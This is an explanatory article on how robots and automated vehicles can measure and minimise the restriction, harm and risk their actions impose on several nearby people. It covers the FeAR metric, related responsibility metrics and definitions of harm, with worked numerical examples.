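# Choosing a socially optimal action when an autonomous agent affects several people

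## The choice an autonomous agent faces among several people

Robots and automated vehicles increasingly share spaces with people. Their actions usually affect several people at once, and making room for one person often takes room from another. One proposal from robotics is to work out how much each possible action would restrict each person, combine the figures, and call the action with the lowest total socially optimal. This raises engineering questions about what to measure and ethical questions about whether a low total is the right goal.

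An automated car may have one vehicle coming up behind it and another cutting across its path in front. Braking gives the crossing vehicle more room and the one behind less, and accelerating does the opposite. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, simulated three versions of this scene. The car collided with the vehicle behind when it braked and with the crossing vehicle when it accelerated hard. Gentle acceleration avoided both collisions but left the crossing vehicle with fewer safe moves than if the car had held its speed.

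In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses how to move, such as a driver with a car, a pedestrian or a robot. The ego agent is the autonomous one whose next action is being chosen. An affected person is anyone whose options, safety or welfare that action changes. The technical papers say "affected agent", and their measure applies equally to humans and machines. A stake is a possible loss or gain for a person from the choice, such as an injury, a delay or a change in freedom of movement.

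### What a planner does

A planner is the software that chooses the ego agent's movements. It generates candidate actions, predicts what everyone else will do in the near future, scores each candidate, and executes the one with the best score. It then repeats these steps, because the scene has changed.

George and colleagues walk through one pass of this loop in a crowded simulated crossing with eight agents. The ego agent has two others moving alongside it and two coming towards it, and it is moving past three more in near-gridlock. Each candidate action is an acceleration with a certain strength and direction. Because the possible accelerations are continuous, the researchers divided them into a finite grid and checked every option on it. To simplify the predictions, they assumed that the ego agent predicted everyone else's movements correctly. A real planner would need a prediction model,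 and that model's errors would affect the planner's choices.

Each candidate action gets seven scores, one for each of the other agents. The researchers call an action assertive towards a person if it reduces that person's collision-free options, and courteous if it increases them. Most of the candidates were courteous to some agents and assertive to others, so the planner has to combine the seven scores into one before it can rank the actions. Planners already combine safety and efficiency in a similar way, and the researchers consider adding responsibility towards other people promising and under-explored. Their calculation is slow because it goes through all the possible actions of all the agents. This makes it poorly suited to real-time driving, so they suggest using its results to train a faster system.

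The scores are based on the joint action, which is the list of actions that all the agents take in the same time window. Whether one agent's move is safe or dangerous depends on what the others do. Braking, for example, does no harm if the vehicle behind brakes too. The scores also rely on counterfactual comparisons, which show what changes when one agent takes a different action and everyone else's actions stay the same.

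Ordinary causal reasoning substitutes inaction for the agent's action and considers what would have happened. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) points out that this has no clear answer in traffic, because everyone is always doing something, and a car standing still in a lane affects others as surely as a moving one. The paper instead substitutes a baseline action, the normally expected one, which it calls the move de rigueur. Its measure, feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), is the share of a person's collision-free actions that another agent's action removes relative to that baseline. By definition, an agent that takes its baseline action scores zero towards everybody.

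### Causing an outcome and being to blame for it

The 2023 paper opens with an automated vehicle that brakes sharply for a child who has walked into the road. The car behind runs into the automated vehicle, which raises the question of who is responsible for the collision.

The automated vehicle is causally responsible, at least in part, for what happened to the car behind, because its braking made a difference to the outcome. Causal responsibility does not depend on blame, intention or knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but we may well doubt that they are to blame for it. A young child can also cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

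*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions for each further kind of responsibility, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The table gives the conditions in shortened form.

| Kind of responsibility | What has to be true | Can an AI system bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent was a cause of the outcome, though perhaps not the only or the main one | Yes |
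| Legal liability for negligence | The agent owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty | No |
| Moral authorship of the outcome | The agent was a cause, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences | No |
| Moral accountability (deserving blame) | Moral authorship, plus a failure to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care and respect | No |

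The "no" entries rest on two grounds. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues hold that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. An inquiry that begins with the vehicle's braking therefore has to go on to the people and companies behind the vehicle, but it can easily stop too early. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, although investigators had also documented serious engineering failures.

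The usual reason for measuring causation first is that it appears in every row of the table. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, illustrates the intuition that our actions connect us to outcomes only through what they cause. Two people fire at the same victim at the same moment. If the autopsy finds that only one bullet arrived, we conclude that the other shooter is responsible for trying to kill, but not for the death. Psychologists who study how people assign blame and praise also treat causal responsibility as a primary condition, according to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

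Sartorio herself thinks the intuition is wrong. In her counterexample, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Neither knows what the other will do, and each decides to go on reading a magazine. She argues that each worker is responsible for the explosion, because otherwise each one's misconduct would excuse the other's. Yet she also argues that neither worker's failure to press the button caused it. If the second button had jammed, pressing the first would have achieved nothing. If we still counted the failure to press it as a cause, we would have to count almost any omission as a cause of almost anything. The first worker's causal role is the same when the second button goes unpressed because the other worker is idle.

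How serious this problem is depends on the account of causation. Porter and colleagues suggest a broad test, on which a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. One unpressed button was sufficient, so each idle worker counts as a cause. This preserves the link between causation and responsibility, but Sartorio thinks it is too much to accept. FeAR, as defined in the 2023 and 2025 papers, is closer to the narrow view, since it is calculated by changing one agent's action at a time and checking for a difference. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of innocence when several agents act together. For this reason, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to groups in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. They state that moral responsibility depends on intention, knowledge and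 wrongdoing as well as causal contribution, and they leave those three aside.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The same calculation can help an accident investigator determine who caused a crash and help a planner decide what to do next. Philosophers call the first kind of question backward-looking and the second forward-looking. The investigator has a record of the joint action. George and colleagues imagine running FeAR over a large set of traffic recordings and flagging the high scores, after which human experts would examine what the drivers knew, their motives and what the law required. The planner has to predict most of the joint action, so the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

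Philosophers usually use "forward-looking responsibility" to mean a duty. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a parent is responsible for caring for a child, meaning that the parent ought to do so. The FeAR papers use the phrase differently, for an estimate of how much causal responsibility an agent would have if it took a given action. The estimate does not include a duty, so someone has to add one, for instance by instructing the planner to keep the estimate low.

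*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes an instruction of this kind as a natural way to build a definition of responsibility into a machine: require the system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. In effect, the planner works out in advance what an investigator would conclude afterwards. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) distinguishes causal responsibility from "agentive" responsibility, which requires that the agent knew its actions could or would lead to the outcome. A planner that has just computed a likely collision arguably meets that knowledge condition in a way that a startled human driver does not. On Porter and colleagues' account, the planner still would not be a moral agent, though its designers would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the crash.

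An agent that avoids being responsible for harm does not necessarily prevent harm. If other people are about to hurt each other and the ego agent could stop them by accepting some loss, a rule that considers only the harm it causes may give it no reason to step in. Whether it should step in depends largely on what the designer means by the best action.

### Two meanings of "socially optimal"

In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues compare braking with hard acceleration in the scene with the vehicle behind and the vehicle crossing. They call acceleration socially optimal because it is courteous to the agent behind and only lightly assertive towards the one in front, and so minimises the middle agent's causal responsibility for the others. Both actions end in a collision, but FeAR counts the options that people have left, so it can rank the actions without taking the collisions into account.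 When the researchers later have an agent choose among many actions, they add avoiding collisions as a separate requirement.

The term "least influence" can also mislead, because the rule minimises restriction. It counts lost options as positive and added options as negative, so the agent that adds the most options for others gets the lowest score, though it may have a great deal of influence in the everyday sense.

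Economists, by contrast, call an outcome socially optimal when it maximizes social welfare, which is the value of some formula that combines how well off each person is. On this view, restriction matters only as far as it makes people worse off.

Minimising restriction and maximising welfare can lead to different actions. Suppose three people are walking towards a doorway, and a slippery solvent has spread across the floor on the other side, where they cannot see it. A cleaning robot that has detected the spill can either wait by the wall, which is its baseline action, or block the doorway. Waiting scores zero towards all three people. Blocking the doorway removes every move that would take them through it, so the robot is assertive towards each of them. A planner that minimises restriction would therefore have the robot wait, while one that maximises welfare would have it block the doorway,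 which all three people would want if they knew about the spill.

A defender of the influence measure can reply that the designer could change the definition of a feasible action. The 2025 paper defines it as one that avoids collisions, but the researchers say that other definitions would also work, such as one that rules out near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules. If the designer also rules out stepping onto solvent, the robot takes away nothing that the three people had, and its score drops to zero. This works only because the designer has decided beforehand which options are worth having. That decision is a judgement about welfare, and a reader of the final score is unlikely to notice it because it is made in the definition of "feasible".

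### The designer's decisions

Anyone who builds or assesses such a planner has to make several decisions in order, because each one uses the result of the one before.

The designer first decides what to measure, such as collision-free options or the probability and severity of injury. The designer must also decide whose stakes count, and how much. If the vehicle behind in the opening scene were a bicycle and the crossing one a lorry, losing the same amount of room would affect the cyclist and the lorry driver very differently. More people may also be affected than first appears. George and colleagues describe a car that pushes into an intersection and makes a second car slow down, which forces a third car behind it to slow down too.

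The designer must next choose a comparison action. Holding a steady speed is a simple baseline, but most people expect a driver to slow down when someone is in front, so the same action can look courteous compared with one baseline and assertive compared with the other. The designer then needs an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the effects on several people into one score. In the eight-agent crossing, George and colleagues found that different rules could select vastly different actions from the same figures.

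Finally, a low total can still include a heavy burden on one person, and a designer may decide that the ego agent must not do certain things to anyone, whatever the others would gain. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. It has to be separate from the score, because enough small benefits to other people can always outweigh a burden that is only added to the total.

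## Measuring how far one agent restricts another

A FeAR score comes from counting the affected person's collision-free options twice and comparing the results.

### The formula

Let B be the number of options the person has when the ego agent takes its baseline action, and A the number under the action it actually takes. Then:

FeAR = (B − A) / (B + ε), with −1 and 1 as the limits

George and colleagues based this 2023 formula on intuitions about how certain cases should score. An agent whose action leaves someone with no safe move should score 1, because that person is then unsafe whatever they do and the agent should bear full responsibility for their state. An agent whose action changes nothing should score 0, and scores in between should rise as the action removes more of the person's safe options. Comparing with a baseline keeps the score from including limits the ego agent didn't cause.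 Someone in a dead end already has few options, and the score measures only how the agent's action changes them.

The constant ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. It matters only when the person would have no options under the baseline action. If the actual action also leaves no options, the numerator and the score are both zero. If the actual action gives the person any options, the fraction becomes a very large negative number, which the limit raises to −1.

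Apart from that case, the limits affect only very courteous actions. An agent can't take away more options than a person has, so positive scores never exceed 1, but it can add any number of options. If a person has four options and the ego agent gives them four more, it scores −1, and it would score the same for giving them forty more. A change and its reversal also get scores of different sizes, because the divisor is the baseline count each time. Cutting someone from ten options to five scores +0.5, while raising someone from five to ten scores −1.

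The FeAR papers also give every agent a score towards itself, using a separate formula that divides the options the agent has, given what everyone else actually does, by the options it would have if everyone else took their baseline actions. George and colleagues suggest reading this as the feasible action space *remaining*. A self-score of 1 means that the others leave the agent at least as free as their baseline actions would, and 0 means that they leave it no safe move. A high self-score is therefore good for the agent, unlike a high score towards someone else, which is bad for that person. An agent's own action doesn't affect its self-score, so a planner cannot raise the ego agent's self-score by picking a different action for it in the same time window.

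### Two agents on a lane

The 2023 version runs on a grid. In each time window an agent can stay put or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 possible moves. The simulation treats a move off the map as a collision.

In the simplest case, two agents share a single lane with one empty cell between them, and the baseline action for both is to stay put. If the left-hand agent stays, the right-hand agent has six feasible moves: move one cell left into the gap, stay put, or move one to four cells right. The table shows how the left-hand agent's choice changes that number.

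| Left-hand agent's move | Feasible moves of the right-hand agent | FeAR |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put (baseline) | 6 | (6 − 6) / 6 = 0 |
| One cell left, away from the other | 7 | (6 − 7) / 6 = −0.17 |
| One cell right, into the gap | 5 | (6 − 5) / 6 = +0.17 |

The right-hand agent also moves by a single cell, but it has a larger effect on the left-hand agent because that agent is near the end of the lane and starts with only four feasible moves. A step away from the left-hand agent therefore scores −0.25, and a step towards it scores +0.25.

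If both agents step into the gap, they collide, and the left-hand agent scores +0.17 while the other scores +0.25. If the left-hand agent steps right while the other moves away to the right, they don't collide, but the left-hand agent still scores +0.17. The score reflects how many safe moves the affected agent had, regardless of which one it took. This makes FeAR sensitive to near misses, but it also means a high score is not evidence that anything went wrong.

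Third parties' actions can change the score. George and colleagues simulated an intersection where a middle agent has one agent approaching from behind and a third crossing ahead. The rear agent, moving at top speed, scores 0.7 towards the middle agent if the third agent drives across and 0.4 if the third agent waits. The score is lower in the second case because the middle agent has more options, so the same move by the rear agent removes a smaller share of them. A designer therefore cannot give a manoeuvre a fixed score in advance.

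The researchers also generated 10,000 random situations with four agents on a lane ten cells long, and examined those with the lowest and highest sum of scores, squared so that positive and negative scores wouldn't cancel out. In the lowest case, every agent in effect stayed where it was. In the highest, the agents severely restricted whoever was in front of them while making room for those behind. Nobody collided, but if any agent except the rearmost had stayed put, it would have caused a collision for everyone behind it. So the scores can identify traffic in which each agent's safety depends on the others' next moves, even when the traffic flows smoothly.

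### From cells to continuous movement

Real movement does not come in cells. In the continuous version of FeAR, from 2025, an area takes the place of the count. The calculation has five steps:

1. An action is a constant acceleration with a certain strength and direction, which the agent keeps up for the whole time window. Together with the starting position and speed, it fixes the agent's path.
2. The accelerations open to the affected person form a two-dimensional space, which the researchers divide into small patches.
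3. They check the patches for collisions. They draw a square around every agent, cut the time window into short intervals, and for each interval take the convex hull of the square's first and last positions, meaning the smallest shape without dents that contains both. If an agent's hull overlaps another agent's hull or an obstacle, the two collide. An agent that collides stays at its last safe position for the rest of the window.
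4. They add up the area of the patches that are free of collisions. The total is the person's feasible action space.
5. They repeat the calculation with the ego agent's baseline action, and put the two areas into the formula in place of A and B.

In one of the researchers' examples, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down to let it through. The baseline for both is to hold their speed and direction. The robot's action shrinks the pedestrian's feasible area by 30%, so the robot scores 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian enlarges the robot's area by 10% and scores −0.1. The pedestrian's self-score falls to 0.7, while the robot's stays at 1. The pedestrian mainly loses the gentle accelerations, so walking on more or less as before has become dangerous.

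In another example, one agent follows another. If the rear agent accelerates, it scores 0.5 towards the front agent because it halves that agent's feasible area, and slowing down is no longer feasible for the front agent. If the front agent then brakes lightly, it scores 0.2 towards the rear agent, and the two collide. With FeAR, responsibility for the collision is assessed separately for each agent. For the front agent, its self-score and the rear agent's score towards it are both 0.5, so the two share responsibility equally. For the rear agent, its self-score is 0.8 and the front agent's score towards it is 0.2. The researchers suggest that this could help divide the cost of the damage separately for each vehicle.

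An agent can score as less assertive on FeAR when it speeds up than when it slows down, although people tend to associate speeding up with pushiness. In a scene where two moving agents are about to cross paths, one of them scores +0.1 towards the other if it slows down and −0.2 if it accelerates, because accelerating takes it out of the other's way quickly and slowing down keeps it there longer. A planner with a simple rule such as "when in doubt, slow down" would therefore be assertive in this scene, even though its speed would not suggest it.

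FeAR also works where standard traffic measures do not apply. Time to collision, for instance, is undefined for two agents whose paths never meet. When two simulated agents accelerated past each other on separate paths, each still removed some of the other's options, and their FeAR values were 0.2 and 0.1.

The most complicated example is the crowded crossing with eight agents. Four of them are in a ring at the centre, each accelerating across another agent's path. Each restricts the agent in front of it, but also makes way for the agent on its right, which would run into it if it stopped. The four agents therefore prevent a gridlock, even though their acceleration makes them look like aggressors. Courtesy depends on position as well as action. Three agents in the same scene are moving side by side in the same way, but the one nearest to the oncoming traffic is more courteous to it than the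 one furthest away.

In all these examples, the affected agent's choice does not change how assertive others score towards it, so reacting badly cannot raise their scores. In the scene with one vehicle behind the car and another cutting across in front, these vehicles score 0.2 and 0.1 towards the car whether it brakes, accelerates gently or accelerates hard.

### People who are already hemmed in

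Removing two of a person's options scores 0.1 if they had twenty and 0.5 if they had four. The researchers found the same effect when they added walls and lane boundaries to their continuous scenes. The obstacles reduced the affected agents' options under both the baseline and the actual action, and the scores went up. The effect also applies to courteous actions, so a planner that minimises FeAR has a stronger incentive to free people who have few options and to avoid restricting them further.

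The increase occurs only if the obstacle and the ego agent block different options. Suppose a row of parked trolleys blocks all of a pedestrian's moves to the left, and a robot drives along behind the trolleys. In an open hall, the robot would have blocked those moves and scored above zero. Here the trolleys already block them, so the robot scores 0 however close it comes.

### What FeAR takes for granted

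The continuous version treats agents as point masses that can accelerate in any direction. This is reasonable for pedestrians and some robots, but a car cannot move sideways, so this version would count options its driver doesn't have. The grid version simplifies further by giving every agent the same 17 moves. A designer who gave everyone in a hospital the same moves would overestimate the options of a patient on crutches and underestimate how much a robot restricts that patient.

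Each score covers one time window and ignores how the agents got into the situation, so if an agent cornered somebody a moment ago, that does not count against it in the next window. The score also misses manoeuvres with more than one part, such as braking and then moving off, because a single constant acceleration cannot represent them. A person who can escape only by such a manoeuvre therefore appears to have no way out.

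George and colleagues treat all of an agent's possible actions as equally likely instead of estimating how likely the agent is to choose each one. They therefore don't need a model of human behaviour, which could be wrong. The drawback is that a sudden leap backwards counts as much as walking on towards the door. A robot that blocks the one move a person wanted to make, and leaves nineteen that the person would never consider, scores only 0.05.

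FeAR also leaves out knowledge and intention, and its scores for individuals can miss agents that block the same options together.

There is still little evidence that FeAR measures the right thing. In the case studies, the researchers checked the scores against their own intuitions about who is being pushy, in scenes they designed or generated. They did not compare the scores with the judgements of people who were in the way. George and colleagues also acknowledged in 2026 that using grid worlds and agents that do not adapt limits how far their results apply to real interactions.

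### Who gave way

FeAR describes a single moment, but someone who has watched a robot and a pedestrian avoid each other may want to know which of them did the avoiding over the whole encounter. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, showed that one cannot tell this from the usual measures of robot navigation. People adapt quickly to a robot that ignores them, so even a crude robot has few collisions and can look competent.

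The researchers placed a simulated robot and a simulated human 20 metres apart, each heading for the other's starting point. Each could be compliant, making room for the other, or carry straight on. The researchers ran all four combinations and scored them with ten common metrics. The five metrics based on distance or predicted collisions were the same whether only the human or only the robot gave way. The other five measure speed and smoothness, and where they differed between these two runs, the robot that carried straight on scored better. Its maximum jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 0, compared with 0.88 for the robot that gave way.

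Wenzel and Probst propose a metric called Responsibility. It is based on the distance at which two agents would pass each other if both kept their current velocity. If r is their relative position and v their relative velocity, that distance is d = |r × v| / |v|. The conflict potential is then max(0, 1 − d / (s₁ + s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the agents' radii. It is 1 when the agents are heading straight for each other and 0 when they would miss.

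At every time step, the calculation compares the current conflict potential with what it would have been if one agent had kept its velocity from the previous step. The difference is that agent's contribution. Its Responsibility is the total reduction it achieved over the encounter, divided by the conflict potential at the start. A high Responsibility means the agent gave way, which is almost the opposite of the word's meaning in the FeAR papers, where a high FeAR means the agent got in the way.

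In the four head-on runs, when only one agent gave way, it scored 1 and the other scored 0. When both gave way, they scored 0.5 each, and when neither did, they scored 0 each and collided. A second measure, the conflict intensity, is the conflict potential summed over time. It was 10.26 when neither agent gave way, 4.91 when one did and 3.89 when both did. The second agent giving way reduced the intensity only slightly, because one was enough to resolve the conflict. Early reactions reduce the intensity more than late ones, even if the agents pass at the same distance.

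An extended version from September 2025 adds an Engagement metric, which measures how much each agent worsened a conflict, for instance by turning towards someone. It also has a separate share for "time", which covers changes that happened without either agent acting. In one test, a robot met two pedestrians walking together and had three ways past them.

| Robot's route | Robot's Responsibility towards pedestrian A | Robot's Responsibility towards pedestrian B | Robot's Engagement with pedestrian B |
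|---|---|---|---|
| Left of both | 57% | No conflict | None |
| Between them | 41% | 25% | 56% |
| Right of both | 49% | 61% | 20% |

The researchers considered the left-hand route best and the route between the two pedestrians worst, and the robot's average Responsibility puts the routes in the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers chose the ranking themselves, and the averages for the left-hand and right-hand routes are close, at 57% and 55%. Engagement separates these two routes more clearly. On the right-hand route, the robot turned towards one pedestrian while avoiding the other.

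A larger test sent a robot across a 10 by 10 metre square with 20 simulated pedestrians, 50 times with each of three controllers. A robot that ignored everyone had a Responsibility of zero, and the pedestrians did nearly all the avoiding. A robot that reacted only within one metre had a median Responsibility of about 3%. A robot with the pedestrians' controller, which reacted early, reached about 33%.

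Engagement also rose, from zero for the robot that ignored everyone to about 23% for the one that reacted early, because a robot that manoeuvres more also turns towards people more often. Low Engagement is therefore a poor goal by itself, since a planner that minimised it could drive straight ahead and leave everyone else to move out of the way. FeAR has a similar weakness if the baseline is holding a steady speed, because a robot that keeps going without slowing down is then following its baseline and scores zero towards everybody.

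Personal space is easier to include. In a test where a robot overtook a pedestrian who could not see it, the robot had a Responsibility of 100% for avoiding the collision. The researchers then increased the radius of both agents in the calculation from half a metre to one metre, so that passing too close also counted as a conflict. The robot's share fell to 64%, and the remaining 36% went to "time", because the robot had avoided hitting the pedestrian but had still come uncomfortably close.

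The metrics count early cooperation that FeAR can miss. The two agents in the head-on test moved at about one metre per second and needed about ten seconds to meet. If FeAR were calculated over a two-second window, nothing the two walkers could do would cause a collision in that time, so an early step aside would score 0. Responsibility counts that step as a contribution to resolving the conflict. Because it covers the whole encounter, it also measures how much each agent contributed.

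FeAR is the better tool for crowded or enclosed places. Responsibility and Engagement cover only two agents at a time, so they can't represent a person caught between a robot and a wall. They also use constant velocity as the baseline, which suits open spaces, whereas FeAR can use any baseline the designer chooses. Responsibility and Engagement can also give wrong results when two agents' movements depend closely on each other. In one simulation, two agents walked side by side, each blocking the other's way, and gradually slowed down. Both were scored as reducing the conflict, although it hardly changed.

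Whether any of these numbers indicates good or poor behaviour depends on the context. Zero Responsibility is acceptable for a pedestrian being overtaken from behind, but usually poor behaviour for a robot that meets someone head-on. The tests were all simulations, and the researchers plan to compare the metrics with recordings of real pedestrians and then ask people how much cooperation they expect from a robot.

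### An invented corridor

This example and its numbers are invented. A delivery robot drives along a corridor with three people in it. Ana walks towards it with plenty of space around her. Ben is between the robot and the wall and has very little room. Chi is further ahead. The robot's baseline action is to keep its current speed and direction, which leaves Ana 20 feasible actions, Ben 4 and Chi 10.

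The robot has three alternatives. It can swerve towards Ben's side of the corridor, which gives Ana more room. It can slow down. Or it can speed up, which takes it past Ben sooner and brings it closer to Ana. Each cell in the table gives the number of options the person would have, followed by the robot's FeAR towards that person.

| Robot's action | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going (baseline) | 20 (0) | 4 (0) | 10 (0) |
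| Swerve | 30 (−0.50) | 2 (+0.50) | 12 (−0.20) |
| Slow down | 21 (−0.05) | 4 (0) | 11 (−0.10) |
| Speed up | 12 (+0.40) | 7 (−0.75) | 10 (0) |

Swerving gives Ana ten more options, so her score is (20 − 30) / 20 = −0.50. It takes two options from Ben, so his score is (4 − 2) / 4 = +0.50. The two scores are the same size, although Ana gains five times as many options as Ben loses. Speeding up takes eight options from Ana, for a score of +0.40, and gives Ben three, for a score of −0.75.

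## Accounting for what each person stands to lose

In the invented corridor example, the robot's swerve scores +0.50 towards Ben and −0.50 towards Ana. Those scores stay the same whether Ben is steady on his feet or likely to break a hip if the robot knocks him over. A designer who wants the scores to reflect such differences has to define a person's stake, which could be the number of options they have, the harm they suffer, the risk they run, or their power over what happens to them later.

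### The number of options

FeAR treats freedom of movement as a quantity, so a person with more feasible actions is freer. Economists have asked when it makes sense to measure freedom this way. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions has to rank people's freedom by counting the options open to them. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out these assumptions.

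1. Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

By the first assumption, someone who can only walk on is as free as someone who can only stand still. By the third, the two remain equally free if both can also turn back. The proof repeats this step, swapping one option at a time, to show that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. The second and third assumptions then imply that every larger menu offers more freedom than every smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive".

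The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that the value of the options matters. Counting options implies that a person choosing among three terrible ones is as free as a person choosing among three excellent ones. Sen's approach, as Foster describes it, considers people's real freedom to be and do what they value and have reason to value. On this view, the first assumption is wrong, because a person whose only option is good and a person whose only option is bad are not equally free.

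Foster's analysis confirms that the ranking has to be a count mainly because of this assumption. If we weaken the other two to versions that few people would dispute, the ranking still has to be a count, but the count may stop at a limit, after which further options add nothing. In the invented corridor, a limit of ten would remove the benefit of swerving for Ana, who goes from 20 options to 30, and for Chi, who goes from 10 to 12. Ben's fall from four options to two would still count in full.

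The political philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without first valuing each option. He distinguishes two ways freedom can be valuable, which Garnett explains with the example of crossing the street. The freedom to cross has specific value if crossing is worth something to the person. It has non-specific value because it is a freedom, regardless of what it allows the person to do. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), Carter says that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard, not one defined in terms of other goods such as utility or wellbeing. If that is right, a measure that counted only the options people value would not measure freedom.

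Uncertainty about what people want gives a more practical reason to count a person's options. If a planner knew where a pedestrian was going, one good route would be enough. If the pedestrian might want any of several things, a wider range of routes becomes useful. Foster notes that a measure that takes account of preferences can reduce to counting when every order of preference is equally likely. Counting therefore suits a robot among strangers whose plans it can't guess, but it is harder to defend when a person's destination is obvious.

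### Harm

A count of options also leaves out what happens to people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action. They express how well off someone is as a number, the person's utility. In simplified notation:

harm = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

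Here a is the action the agent took, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum excludes cases in which the default would have left the person worse off. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. On average, benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility compared with the default.

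Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, which gives the same survival rate. A planner that looked only at survival would rate the two equally, but doctors prefer the treatment that never kills. The formula reflects this preference because, with no treatment as the default, the safer treatment does no harm, while the other harms 10% of patients, since half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

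Richens and colleagues make an agent averse to harm by multiplying the harm by a constant λ and subtracting the result from the utility. The constant sets how strongly the agent avoids harming people. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, the safer treatment scores 0.8 and the other 0.7. They also used their method to choose drug doses, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. It found doses that were much less harmful than those chosen by the standard method and just as effective.

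Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. If u is the person's actual utility, u′ the utility they would have had under an alternative action, and d the default level, then:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

The formula applies only if the agent's action caused the outcome. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value the formula gives for any of them. Because the formula uses the smaller of d and u′, an agent does no harm by failing to provide more than the default, or more than it could have provided.

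Their restaurant example shows how minimising harm differs from maximising utility. Alice's bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5, giving all of it does the waiter no harm, because she could not have given more. Giving only $1 does harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, maximising the waiter's utility means tipping all $30, while minimising harm only requires tipping at least $20.

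A robot that minimised harm would also give no weight to making people better off than their default. Suppose that, in the invented corridor example, utility depends only on room to move, and each person's default is the room they have if the robot keeps going. Swerving then harms Ben, and the extra room it gives Ana does not offset that harm.

The two definitions also differ on causation. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone choosing whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. It mistakenly bombs refugees whom rebels from the other camp were about to kill. The drone did no harm under a simple comparison of outcomes, since the refugees would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues define causation in a way that allows some facts to be held fixed, such as the fact that the rebels had not yet attacked, so the bombing counts as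 the cause of the deaths and as harm. Richens and colleagues have a separate measure for complicated cases that takes into account the path that led to an outcome.

Even in the medical example, the definitions give different figures. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after the safer treatment, the riskier one would have saved four in five, so the safer treatment harms 16% of patients. The riskier one harms 20%, because Beckers and colleagues count it as the cause of every death that follows it, even if the disease would have killed the patient anyway. Both sets of figures favour the safer treatment, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four because the researchers assess causation differently.

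### Risk

A planner acts before it knows the outcome, so it has to work with probabilities. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Suppose that in the corridor example, speeding up creates a 0.001 chance of lightly knocking Ana, with a severity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swerving creates a 0.0002 chance of crushing Ben against the wall, with a severity of 0.9.

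- Risk to Ana from speeding up: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
- Risk to Ben from swerving: 0.0002 × 0.9 = 0.00018

The accident with Ana is five times as likely as the one with Ben, but the risk to Ben is 1.8 times as large as the risk to Ana. A planner that minimised the probability of a collision would wrongly prioritise avoiding the accident with Ana.

Most risk-minimising planners estimate risk from the vehicle's own perspective. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that the same encounter can carry different risks for the people in it, for two reasons. A collision between a car and a cyclist is much worse for the cyclist. One person may also be less certain than the other about what the other will do. An automated vehicle overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of the other car, while that driver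 doesn't know it is there. Cutting in can then be low-risk for the automated vehicle but alarming for the other driver.

In their February 2026 study, the researchers built a planner that balances risk against progress along a planned route, and gave it three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk to the automated vehicle, the altruistic setting minimises the risk to the other road users, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. In each setting, the planner averages the risk over the other road users and adds it up over the next few moments.

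To estimate how risky its plan looks to another driver, the automated vehicle has to estimate how uncertain that driver is about the vehicle's next move. Models of this uncertainty are still at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set it by hand to low, moderate or high. They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway driving. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner, which does not respond to other drivers' uncertainty, and once at each uncertainty level with each of the two planners that do.

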